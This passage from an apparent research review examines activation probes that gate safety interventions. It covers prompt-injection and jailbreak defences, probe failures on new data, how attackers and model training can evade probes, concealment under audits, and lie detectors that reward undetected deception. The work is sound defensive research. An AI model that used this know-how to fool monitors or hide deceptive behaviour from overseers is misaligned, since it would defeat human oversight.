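With the probe, three tasks improved, two didn't change and one got worse. The average change was +0.47, or +0.16 excluding the liar paradox task. With only three runs per condition, differences of 0.8 in either direction would be common by chance. Khan and Khan also found that quality sometimes matched or exceeded the baseline when the system hadn't intervened. They tentatively call this a presence effect and list random variation among the possible explanations. Random variation seems the most likely.

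Khan and Khan recommend such guidance for tasks prone to loops or digressions, and advise against it for structured tasks such as choosing a database. The results for individual tasks don't support this distinction. They give the probe's average effect on the two structured tasks as 0.00, but the figures in the table average +0.37, close to the +0.44 for the two open-ended tasks (consciousness and the startup).

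Khan and Khan acknowledge that theirs is a feasibility study, and the probe was barely tested. Only three of its 32 training examples for this experiment showed an agent in trouble, which was too few for cross-validation. The AUROC of 0.840 that they report comes from an earlier set of 35 examples. The labels came from the model's own judgements, and the training tasks overlapped with the test tasks. No condition gave guidance at every check, so the study can't show whether choosing when to give it helped.

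### Safety reminders

Dong and colleagues' experiment on planted instructions is a much better test, because they tested the same protective passage with and without a gate, as well as simpler reminders that were always present. The table averages their results over six models, with 3,408 attack trials and 291 clean runs for each model and defence.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Clean tasks completed |
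|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 77.4% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 18.0% | 78.1% |
| Reminder after every tool result | 8.2% | 75.9% |
| General safety passage at every turn | 17.6% | 68.8% |
| Protective passage at every turn | 2.6% | 65.9% |
| Protective passage when the probe fires | 2.7% | 75.9% |

With the gate, the passage stopped almost as many attacks as it did when it was always inserted, and it lowered scores on clean tasks by 1.5 points instead of 11.5. A random gate would have to insert the passage nearly every time to stop as many attacks, so it would lower clean-task scores by nearly the full 11.5 points.

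The reminder after every tool result needs no probe and had the same effect on clean tasks as the probe-gated passage, but it let through three times as many attacks. The difference comes mostly from the models that were easiest to attack. For Qwen3-8B, 18.2 per cent of attacks succeeded with the reminder and 2.9 per cent with the gated passage. For Qwen3.5-27B the figures were 0.1 per cent and zero, and for Gemma-4-31B both were zero. An operator using one of the more resistant models could probably start with the fixed reminder and skip the probe.

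The wording matters as well as the timing. The general safety passage, also inserted into the model's reasoning at every turn, stopped far fewer attacks than the passage about planted instructions. Dong and colleagues found that when a model's reasoning dealt effectively with the risk, the attack failed 92.9 per cent of the time. The passage about planted instructions seems to work by starting that reasoning for the model.

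A gate can also choose which reminder to insert. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes Sentinel, a system that takes two measurements before the answer begins. The first comes from probes on the attention modules and reflects how harmful the request looks. The second measures how far the feed-forward networks push the model towards typical refusal words. A classifier uses both to decide whether to add a reminder to be safe, to be helpful, or to be both, or to add nothing. The table gives averages over eight models.

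| Reminder | Successful jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 88.7% |
| Safety, always | 30.5% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, always | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Both, always | 45.7% | 76.7% |
| Chosen by Sentinel | 35.2% | 55.7% |

A system that picked at random between the safety and helpfulness reminders would have to use the safety reminder 87.5 per cent of the time to match Sentinel's rate of successful jailbreaks. It would then refuse about 82 per cent of the harmless prompts, compared with Sentinel's 56 per cent. The internal signals therefore help Sentinel choose between the reminders better than chance. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests stayed at 0.1 per cent.

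However, Weng and colleagues chose jailbreaks that had already succeeded and harmless prompts that the models had already refused. The original response was wrong in nearly all of these cases, so a reminder could correct many responses but make few worse. The test therefore could not show whether a helpfulness reminder would lead a model to answer harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused. Even the helpfulness reminder cut successful jailbreaks from 96 to 68 per cent, which suggests that some of these attacks depend on exact wording and that almost any added text would disrupt them.

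*How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeRemind, which uses the entropy of the next token instead of a probe. When a line of the model's reasoning ends and the entropy is low, SafeRemind inserts a phrase prompting the model to consider whether the request is safe. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the share of safe responses rose from 53 to 90 per cent on one set of harmful prompts and from 45 to 90.5 per cent on another.

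Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has committed to a line of reasoning, harmful or not. They therefore use it to time reminders, not to detect danger. To support this timing, they report that entropy averaged 1.30 before the models' own questions about safety, compared with 1.45 to 1.55 before other passages. The main results don't separate the effect of the timing from the effect of the phrases, because they compare SafeRemind with other defences and not with the same phrases inserted at random line breaks.

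### Why a correct warning may not help

Safety reminders have worked much better than requests to recheck, probably because the model can already follow them. It needs no new knowledge to ignore a planted instruction, but it may lack the ability to correct a failed calculation.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, measured how often wrong solutions could have been corrected. They had two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, continue their own wrong solutions to hard maths problems up to 16 times from various points. In the most common kind of failure, the model almost never reached the right answer, even from the beginning. In the next most common, it could have succeeded until a particular step, after which it almost never recovered. The least common were near misses, in which the model could still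 reach the right answer from every point tested. Fewer than half of the wrong solutions were recoverable at any stage.

A request to recheck at the end suits near misses best. If one step has ruined the solution, the software has to return to an earlier point, and no single probe that Subhnil and colleagues tested located the step better than a guess based on the solution's length. A search using sampled continuations came within two steps of it about 80 per cent of the time, but required generating a lot of extra text. On the larger model, a probe for wrong answers flagged 53 per cent of near misses and only about 19 per cent of other failures. This suits a recheck gate, because the probe is more likely to flag the failures that a second attempt could fix, but most failures would go unflagged.

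A message that contains new information can correct more wrong answers than a request to revise. In Teo and colleagues' experiment, the AI tutors were much stronger than the student and often gave away the solution. Their messages corrected roughly two-fifths of the wrong answers, compared with 1 in 40 for the revision requests in Yuan and colleagues' test. This comparison is rough because the problems were different.

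Models can also fail to retract a mistake that they have the knowledge to correct. Some systems prompt a model to retract or correct a claim that a probe has flagged. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied how often models do so unprompted. They collected wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked about the facts separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, yet give a different birthplace when asked where she was born. Across three models and two sets of questions, the share of such answers retracted ranged from 1.5 to 26 per cent.

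Yang and Jia found that a probe trained to recognise correct answers on other datasets was better at predicting whether the model would retract an answer than whether the answer was right. They interpret the probe's score as the model's belief at that moment. When they steered the activations towards "wrong", the models retracted more than 70 per cent of all answers, in datasets that included correct answers. A written warning strong enough to make a model abandon its wrong answers may also make it abandon right ones. Even when Yang and Jia steered exactly where a known mistake occurred in a maths problem, the model reached the right answer in only 20 per cent of cases.

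Luo and colleagues saw this kind of self-doubt in their student models. Interrupting a model where it was uncertain was more likely to change its reasoning, but was also likely to make it second-guess correct reasoning.

Neutral wording may reduce the damage from false alarms. In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), software prompted a model to reconsider a step when an internal confidence score fell below 0.5, without telling it to correct an error. Accuracy improved overall, though not equally in every test. The paper cites earlier findings that more forceful instructions can lead a model to comply blindly instead of reasoning about the problem. If 60 per cent of a probe's alarms are correct, a message telling the model that it has made a mistake will be false 40 per cent of the time, so asking it to check is safer.

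## Stress tests with new wording, longer contexts and hostile inputs

A probe's precision depends on its inputs. If 60 per cent of its alarms are correct on the developers' test data, the share may be far lower once users phrase requests differently, paste in whole code repositories or try to evade detection. Sometimes the probe has learned a cue that merely accompanied the problem in its training data, such as a topic, a format, a length or an alarming word. Resetting the alarm threshold can't fix that. Sometimes the probe still ranks problem cases above harmless ones, but all the scores have shifted, so the old threshold gives a different false-positive rate. Resetting the threshold can correct for this shift.

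### Cues that accompany the target

If every harmful training prompt is a question and every harmless one is an instruction, a probe can separate them perfectly by detecting questions, and a test set built the same way won't reveal the mistake. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for such cues in *False Sense of Security*. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from one of two public sets. The table gives the share of prompts classified correctly, as a range over the seven models.

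| Harmful training set | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

A similar question-and-instruction mix-up may explain the second row, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed boundary rather than AUROC, so a shift in scores could also account for part of the collapse.

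In their next, more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also reworded them, the share fell to 17 per cent or less. The classifiers also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the safe questions in XSTest. A simple word-counting classifier scored above 95 per cent on most of the original tests, which shows that those tests were easy.

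Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because they saw it at every layer and with every type of classifier they tried. But all of those classifiers learned from the same narrow data, so the experiment can't show whether the method or the training examples caused the problem. When the researchers asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 per cent of the time on every set. The models could evidently tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the classifiers could use an easier cue in the training examples.

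When a dataset mixes tasks, the task itself can also be a cue. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) re-examines ReDeEP, a detector of invented content, on a dataset that combines three tasks. ReDeEP generally scored lower on the individual tasks than on the whole dataset. This can happen when invented content is more common in one task than in another, because a detector can then raise its score by recognising the task. Reporting each task separately is an easy way to check for this.

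### Planted instructions on screenshots

A probe can score almost perfectly by relying on a cue. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang replayed 80 recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both screenshots and text. They planted an instruction at one step of each task, either as a banner on the screenshot or as text in the page's structure or a tool's output. A linear probe trained on 48 of the tasks and tested on 20 detected the banners with an AUROC of 0.998.

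The researchers then changed what the banner said but kept its position, font and colour. They scored the new banners with the same probe, without retraining it.

| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the real attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

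The probe gave gibberish the same scores as real attacks, so it was mostly detecting text in a banner. But it scored the attack above the harmless instruction in 18 of the 20 tasks, so the text's meaning may have had some influence.

On the two kinds of text attack, the probes reached only 0.705 and 0.771, while a baseline using four numbers, such as the step and the prompt length, reached 1.000. But one of those numbers was the difference in length between the attacked step and a clean copy of it, which no operator would have. More worryingly, the probes scored harmless text of roughly the same length above the attack in 70 and 85 per cent of tasks. A probe trained on both kinds of text attack reached 0.512 on banners, which is about chance.

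With so few test tasks, the true value behind the 0.489 score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.65. The researchers also designed these comparisons after seeing the 0.998 score. A larger test might find a small difference between attacks and gibberish, but probably not one large enough to support the 0.998.

### Short training inputs and long test inputs

A probe that has learned the right thing can still fail on long inputs because of how it pools its scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Google DeepMind. The team's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to tell from ordinary security work. The team trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but the tests included prompts of up to about a million tokens,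 made by combining a request with whole code repositories.

For example, suppose the sum w·h + b is 6 for each of ten consecutive tokens in a harmful request and −1 for every other token, and the gate fires when the pooled value is above 0. The table shows the pooled result at three prompt lengths.

| Pooling | 50 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
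| Attention, harmful tokens weighted 20 times as heavily | 4.8 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean already misses the request at 1,000 tokens. Attention still catches it there, but 900,000 ordinary tokens outweigh even a twentyfold preference.

Taking the maximum score solves this problem, but false alarms become more likely as the prompt gets longer. If one ordinary token in 100,000 wrongly scores 6, and the errors are independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens triggers the gate almost every time. Averaging scores over short windows before taking the maximum helps, because one token at 6 and nine at −1 average −0.3, which is below the threshold.

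Kramár and colleagues tried both approaches. Their probes first pass each token's activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector y. The MultiMax design has several "heads", each with its own learned vector v, and adds up their highest scores:

score = sum over heads of (maximum over tokens of v·y)

The design they selected for further tests computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The table gives error rates in per cent. The weighted error combines the results of all their tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

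| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 6.2 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.5 |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 5.4 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.1 | 20.9 | 38.1 |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.6 |
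| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 2.0 |

The first two probes missed only 14 and 10 per cent of short attacks, so length was the main problem. The moving average fixed this but flagged three-quarters of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The ten-token windows were a better compromise, although they missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks. Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

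Probe design affected the error far more than the random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points. Picking the best one on validation data typically lowered the error by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points for switching from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best design. They also ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the two the researchers kept both used something like MultiMax.

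### Combining the Gemini probe with a prompted classifier

Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge each request, had a lower weighted error than any of the probes, but the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that one of their probes beat every language model, but in their results, both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did better.

The selected probe flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short coding prompts and caught 91 per cent of short attacks. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about 12 per cent of the prompts it flagged would be attacks, so it would be a poor trigger for refusals but a reasonable first stage of a cascade. Kramár and colleagues' cascade sends prompts with inconclusive probe scores to Flash. Passing on about 8 per cent of prompts gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. At one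 setting, the cascade outperformed Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, passing on more prompts made the results worse, which suggests that the probe correctly classified some prompts that Flash got wrong. The margins of error overlap at most settings, so the ranking of the cascades is uncertain.

Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the successful deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, but they don't give error rates from live traffic. They also tested only on prompts, so their results don't show how well a probe would catch an answer that turns harmful partway through. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) follows whole sessions and reports that detection declined as sessions got longer, for both probes and language-model classifiers.

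### Hostile inputs

The Gemini tests included two sets of disguised attacks. The selected probe missed 2.4 per cent of publicly known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7 per cent. On new prompts from automated red-teaming, the probe missed 42 per cent and Flash 21 per cent. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

A probe with a nearly perfect AUROC on familiar attacks can still miss many unfamiliar ones. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tests probes applied while the model generates its answer, and reports an AUROC of at least 0.97 on all seven models. On ten attack templates kept out of training, detection rates ranged from 50 to 87.5 per cent, depending on the model, with false-positive rates of up to 9.5 per cent.

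Dong and colleagues had much better results with planted instructions. Under two kinds of adaptive attack on two models, their probes kept AUROCs between 0.956 and 1.000 without retraining. However, neither attack used the probe's score to search for inputs that would evade it. An attack designed only to fool the agent might not change the features the probe relies on, including any shortcuts based on position or length.

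A probe might also keep detecting ordinary mistakes but fail once an attacker interferes. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, tested this with three models in AgentDojo. They trained logistic regressions on last-layer activations from runs without attacks to predict whether the agent's next tool call would be wrong. They tested the probes on new tasks, with and without three kinds of attack, and compared them with the average entropy of the tokens in the tool call. Each cell gives the AUROC of the probe, then of entropy.

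| Model | No attack | Prompt injection | Tool poisoning | System override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.699 / 0.718 | 0.676 / 0.723 | 0.711 / 0.733 | 0.621 / 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 / 0.799 | 0.642 / 0.819 | 0.642 / 0.799 | 0.575 / 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 / 0.736 | 0.702 / 0.763 | 0.731 / 0.759 | 0.431 / 0.758 |

Prompt injection and tool poisoning made little difference. System override lowered the probe's AUROC on every model. On Qwen2.5-14B it fell below 0.5, meaning the probe tended to score correct calls above wrong ones. Entropy hardly changed.

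The probes were weak even without an attack, perhaps because they always read the last layer and had only 1,027 training examples across the three models. Of 72 statistical comparisons with simpler measures, six were significant after correction, all for Qwen2.5-14B under system override. These results support trying entropy first more than they support a general claim that attacks break probes. Entropy isn't available until the model has written the tool call, but there is still time to block the call.

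### Text the model did not write

Developers often train probes on text from people or other models, because this costs less than collecting and labelling the probed model's own output. The source of the text shouldn't matter much for probes that detect properties of the input, since a user's prompt or a web page always comes from outside the model. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions using synthetic conversations. The probes still worked well on existing datasets, despite false alarms on words such as "emergency".

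Behaviour is a harder case because a model that reads a scripted lie may not be in the state it would be in when lying of its own accord, so a probe trained on the script could learn the wrong thing. Anthropic reports that the probes MacDiarmid and colleagues built from scripted "yes" and "no" answers worked well across several base models and several hidden triggers for the planted misbehaviour. This is encouraging, though it would be useful to repeat the comparison on ordinary deception.

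Several other changes of source did only moderate damage:

- Dong and colleagues made a Chinese version of AgentDojo, on which a probe trained in English reached an AUROC of 0.940 and one trained in Chinese reached 0.976.
- Their largest training set gave an AUROC of 0.965 on two other collections of agent attacks.
- In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a probe that judged whether code was correct fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the programming language changed. The model's own confidence scored 0.64.
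- In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe kept its advantage over confidence on all six models when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material changed.

A probe can lose accuracy on new data and still be the best signal available, because the alternatives may get worse too. Comparing them all on the same new data shows which is best.

### Thresholds on new data and updated models

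If the scores of harmless cases follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false-positive rate at threshold τ is

FPR = 1 − Φ((τ − μ)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1 per cent. If every score rises by half a standard deviation, the same threshold flags 3.4 per cent, and if every score rises by 1.3, it flags about 15 per cent. As long as the scores of problem cases rise by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change at all.

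Changes in the data often cause modest drift in flag rates. In the cyber-misuse tests, thresholds set at 1 per cent on validation data flagged about 2 per cent in testing. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 11.4 per cent on test data for a threshold with a nominal rate of 10 per cent.

Replacing the model can do more damage. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of probes for harmful prompts to flag 1 per cent of harmless ones, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed while swapping in an updated version of the model. Across 18 tests on 16 pairs of public models, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test.

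Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine tests, which differed from the rest in both the kind of update and the format of the prompts. The overall frequency is therefore weak evidence of how often a typical update would cause an increase.

A simple check catches most of these failures. Shire and Kim kept the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, ran them through the new model and estimated the false-positive rate from the mean and spread of the prompts' scores. Across different layers in the first group of tests, the check flagged 91.8 per cent of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8 per cent of the others. A rule based on AUROC flagged 1.9 per cent of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved.

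### When the triggered action fails

A gate fixes a case only if the probe fires and the action succeeds. Suppose the probe still catches 90 per cent of cases on new inputs, but the action's success rate falls from 90 to 60 per cent. The gate then fixes 54 per cent of cases instead of 81 per cent.

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues tested steering without a probe, at one fixed strength for each method. A method had to produce the wanted behaviour reliably on normal inputs, preserve scores on general exams, and keep working when the prompt's role, template or format changed. For refusal, they report results for two methods on four models. None of the eight combinations passed the test on normal inputs, four preserved exam scores, and one kept working under all the changes.

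Steering raised the share of refusal questions that Llama-2-7B answered as intended from 66 per cent to 78 or 82 per cent, depending on the method. Changes of role or template moved the average probability of the intended answer by between −0.05 and +0.13. The most damaging format change lowered it by between 0.10 and 0.27, leaving it close to 0.5 in every case. These were multiple-choice questions, and if they had two options, guessing would give an average of 0.5, so the models may simply have been unable to parse the reformatted questions.

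Multiple-choice results are also weak evidence about written refusals. A fixed refusal message avoids the risk because it works the same way for any prompt.

### Shifts that the gate itself causes

Developers usually train a probe on runs without an intervention, but after an intervention the probe reads activations that the intervention has changed. Steering at one layer affects every later layer, and an inserted warning stays in the context, where it can affect all later tokens through attention.

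Suppose a probe for planted instructions gives a harmless turn a sum of −2, and a warning about planted instructions adds 2.5 because it resembles the text the probe learned to detect. The next harmless turn then scores 0.5, so the gate keeps firing and renewing the warning until the task ends. If the action instead lowers the score without removing the danger, the gate switches off too soon.

In Martorell and Bianchi's experiment, inserting a single question shifted probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. If harmless scores moved that far towards the threshold, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would become about 78 per cent. False positives do not seem to have risen that much in Dong and colleagues' live test, where the agents completed nearly as many clean tasks with the gate as without any defence.

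The most direct remedy is to include the intervention in the training data. Baek and colleagues trained their retrieval probes on answers written both with and without documents, and Gurgurov and colleagues got much better results from steering gates trained together than from gates trained separately. For steering, it also helps to read the probe from a layer before the steered one, because steering can then affect the probe only by changing the words the model writes.

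### Keeping a gate accurate

Varied training data has the most evidence behind it. In Kale and Vishwanath's tests, adding matched harmless examples greatly reduced false alarms, but part of the benefit was specific to those examples. In familiar applications, the retrained probe flagged 11 per cent of harmless notices in the attack format used for training and 49 per cent in two other attack formats. Without the extra examples, the probe flagged 92 per cent of harmless notices in those two other formats. Developers should therefore vary the format of the harmless examples as much as that of the attacks.

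Testing a probe on whole categories of data left out of its training gives an early estimate of how it will do on unfamiliar cases, but only if any misleading cues also change in those categories. When Kale and Vishwanath left out whole applications, their classifier that used only position and length still had an AUROC above 0.9.

Recalibration takes little effort and can restore the false-positive rate, but it doesn't guarantee good detection. In the first nine tests, Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored or new harmless prompts, and the false-positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. When Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds on a new application's own traffic instead of on the training applications, the standard probe's detection of successful attacks rose from 80 to 87 per cent, but the retrained probe's fell from 82 to 74 per cent. The stored prompts also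 need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 stored prompts with harmful ones, the probe caught at most 1.7 per cent of harmful prompts at the reset threshold.

Random audits, in which people label a sample of real traffic, have the least direct evidence. In the closest test, Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled the model update. In three of five attempts, the attacker reduced detection of one category of harm without triggering either the AUROC rule or the false-positive-rate estimate. A check on labelled harmful prompts from all three categories caught every case, but Shire and Kim added this check after seeing the results.

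A fixed set of labelled prompts covers only known problems. Sampling random traffic can reveal new ones, but finding rare problems takes a large sample. If one request in a thousand contains a problem and the gate misses a tenth of them, reviewers have to read about 10,000 unflagged requests to find one miss. They can find misses sooner by concentrating on requests that score just below the threshold. Part of the sample should still be random, because a long prompt will score far below the threshold if averaging over its tokens has diluted the signal.

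## Training experiments in which the model is optimised against the probe

A developer who has a good probe could also use its scores in training, so that the model causes fewer problems and the gate needs to fire less often. But the model might continue to cause the problems and lose only the signal that the probe detects. The gate would then fire less often, just as it would if the training had worked.

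Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 answers contain a problem and the gate catches 900 of them. Training against the probe halves the number of problem answers to 500 but lowers the gate's true-positive rate from 90 to 20 per cent. The gate now catches 100 and misses 400, four times as many as before. The system as a whole performs worse even though the model produces fewer problem answers, and anyone watching only the firing rate would think the problem had almost gone.

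### Why training might defeat a probe

The argument has four premises, and each needs certain conditions to hold:

1. A probe measures a proxy. Its score reflects activations that accompanied the problem in its training data, so some problem answers score low. This matters only if the model produces such answers often enough during training for the training to reinforce them.
2. Training rewards low scores. For evasion to be worthwhile, the problem behaviour must also earn something, such as approval from users who don't notice a lie. If lying earns nothing, training has no reason to preserve it.
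3. The model can lower its score without dropping the behaviour. It might represent the behaviour differently in its activations, or word its answers so that the probe misreads them. A new representation helps only if the probe reads the activations of the model in training. New wording can help even if the probe reads a different model.
4. Evasion is easier to learn than good behaviour. This depends on how many different answers the model tries, how far training lets it move from its starting point, and whether it is able to give a good answer at all.

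The conclusion that the gate stops firing while the problem remains also depends on the developer still using the old probe. If the information is still somewhere in the activations, a newly trained probe may find it.

Economists have studied a similar problem in law enforcement. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, apply this work to audits of AI agents and find that when auditing is stronger, the violations that still occur are better hidden. Rare audits are enough to deter violations if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and agents can't learn in advance which cases will be audited. If agents can erase the evidence, deterring violations requires either making them less rewarding, for example by giving credit for stopping, or making concealment harder.

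### Weaker kinds of pressure

Training a model directly on a probe's score gives it feedback on thousands of its answers. Other uses of the score give it much less information. For example, a developer who compares eight versions of the model and keeps the one that sets off the fewest alarms gives it at most three bits about the probe, since three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of eight versions.

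Even so, choosing the version with the lowest rate can mislead. Suppose the eight versions set off the gate on 2 per cent of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The lowest rate will typically be about 1.4 per cent. If half of the variance comes from real differences in behaviour and half from differences in how well the probe works on each version, only about half of that 0.6-point improvement is real. Repeating the choice over many generations of models would add to the optimisation pressure against the probe.

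Filtering training data with a probe leaves in the problem examples that the probe misses. If the probe has a true-positive rate of 80 per cent, 200 of every 1,000 problem examples remain. A model that imitates them could learn mostly the kind of problem its gate can't detect, even though it was never rewarded for a low probe score.

A developer can also repair the training tasks and leave the model's rewards unchanged. Goodfire suggests using its probes for reward hacking to pause runs in progress and to find broken or impossible tasks, which developers can fix before training further. Fixing the tasks removes opportunities to cheat instead of penalising the cheating that the probe detects, so it should put little pressure on the model to evade the probe.

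### Features as Rewards

The main favourable evidence on direct training also comes from Goodfire. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, to deal with its own invented facts. They collected the model's long answers to factual questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro label the claims using web search. They then trained four probes on the original model's activations and used them in this sequence:

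1. A localisation probe finds the parts of an answer that make a checkable claim.
2. A classification probe estimates whether each claim is false.
3. If its score is high enough, the software asks the model, in a separate context, to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
4. A retraction probe or a correction probe grades the result, and its score becomes part of the training reward.

The reward has three factors:

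reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma model scores legibility and relevance. The reward multiplies these scores by the probe score, so an unreadable reply earns little reward even if its probe score is high. A retraction only has to identify the mistake and admit uncertainty, while a correction also has to supply the right fact. To keep the model being trained from always taking the easier option, the researchers pushed it towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

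At test time, the model writes 32 replies to each flagged claim. The software selects the action that appears in most of them, then inserts the reply with the highest probe score into the answer before the model continues. With these steps, the model produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original.

Most of that reduction depends on the probes still being in use. For every 100 hallucinations by the original model, the trained model produced 90 on its own. Inserting the replies into the answer prevented another 35, because the model made fewer false claims after reading them, and the replies resolved a net 13 of those that remained, leaving 42.

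Prasad and colleagues also ran the probes and prompts on the original model without any training, a setup much like the recheck prompts described earlier. This cut hallucinations by roughly 31 per cent, three times the reduction from the trained model without probes. Training and choosing among 32 replies together account for the other 27 percentage points. A developer willing to run the probes while the model is in use can therefore get about half the benefit without taking any risk in training.

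The model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't achieve the 10 per cent reduction by saying less. Its score on MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2 per cent, and its scores on nine other tests changed by no more than about a point. But Gemini graded the final answers with much the same prompts and tools that it had used to label the probes' training data, so systematic labelling errors could inflate the result, as they could in Obeso and colleagues' tests. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

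Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064, or 90 times as much. Goodfire's summary of *Features as Rewards* gives a cost of roughly $2,500 for the whole run of about 360 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the higher figure for the rewards alone. The probes are far cheaper by either figure, though neither seems to include the cost of the labels needed to train them.

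### Which model the probes read

During training, the reward probes ran on the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations.

Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment can't show this, because the model would have gained no extra reward by changing its representations. The model could still have learned wording that fooled the probes, but Gemini's grades suggest that it mostly learned to write better retractions and corrections.

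The reward probes still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among replies, the rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same whether the probes ran on the original model or the trained one. An operator therefore needs to run only the trained model. This comparison used a single training run, and the researchers say the model might still learn to evade the probes with more training.

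The two probes that find false claims also had to work on the trained model at test time. When the software inserted replies into the answers, 85 per cent of their flags were correct and they caught 56 per cent of hallucinations. These probes were never part of the reward, so they were under much less optimisation pressure.

### When lie detectors produce honesty or evasion

A frozen copy doesn't always prevent evasion. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a case in which undetected lies earned more reward than truthful answers. They built about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an app's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children. When the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer describes the incident and the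 deceptive one denies it.

They trained a linear probe on 5 per cent of the examples and used it to help label the rest. The simulated labellers gave a truthful answer a reward of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the probe catches a share p of lies, the average reward for lying is

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

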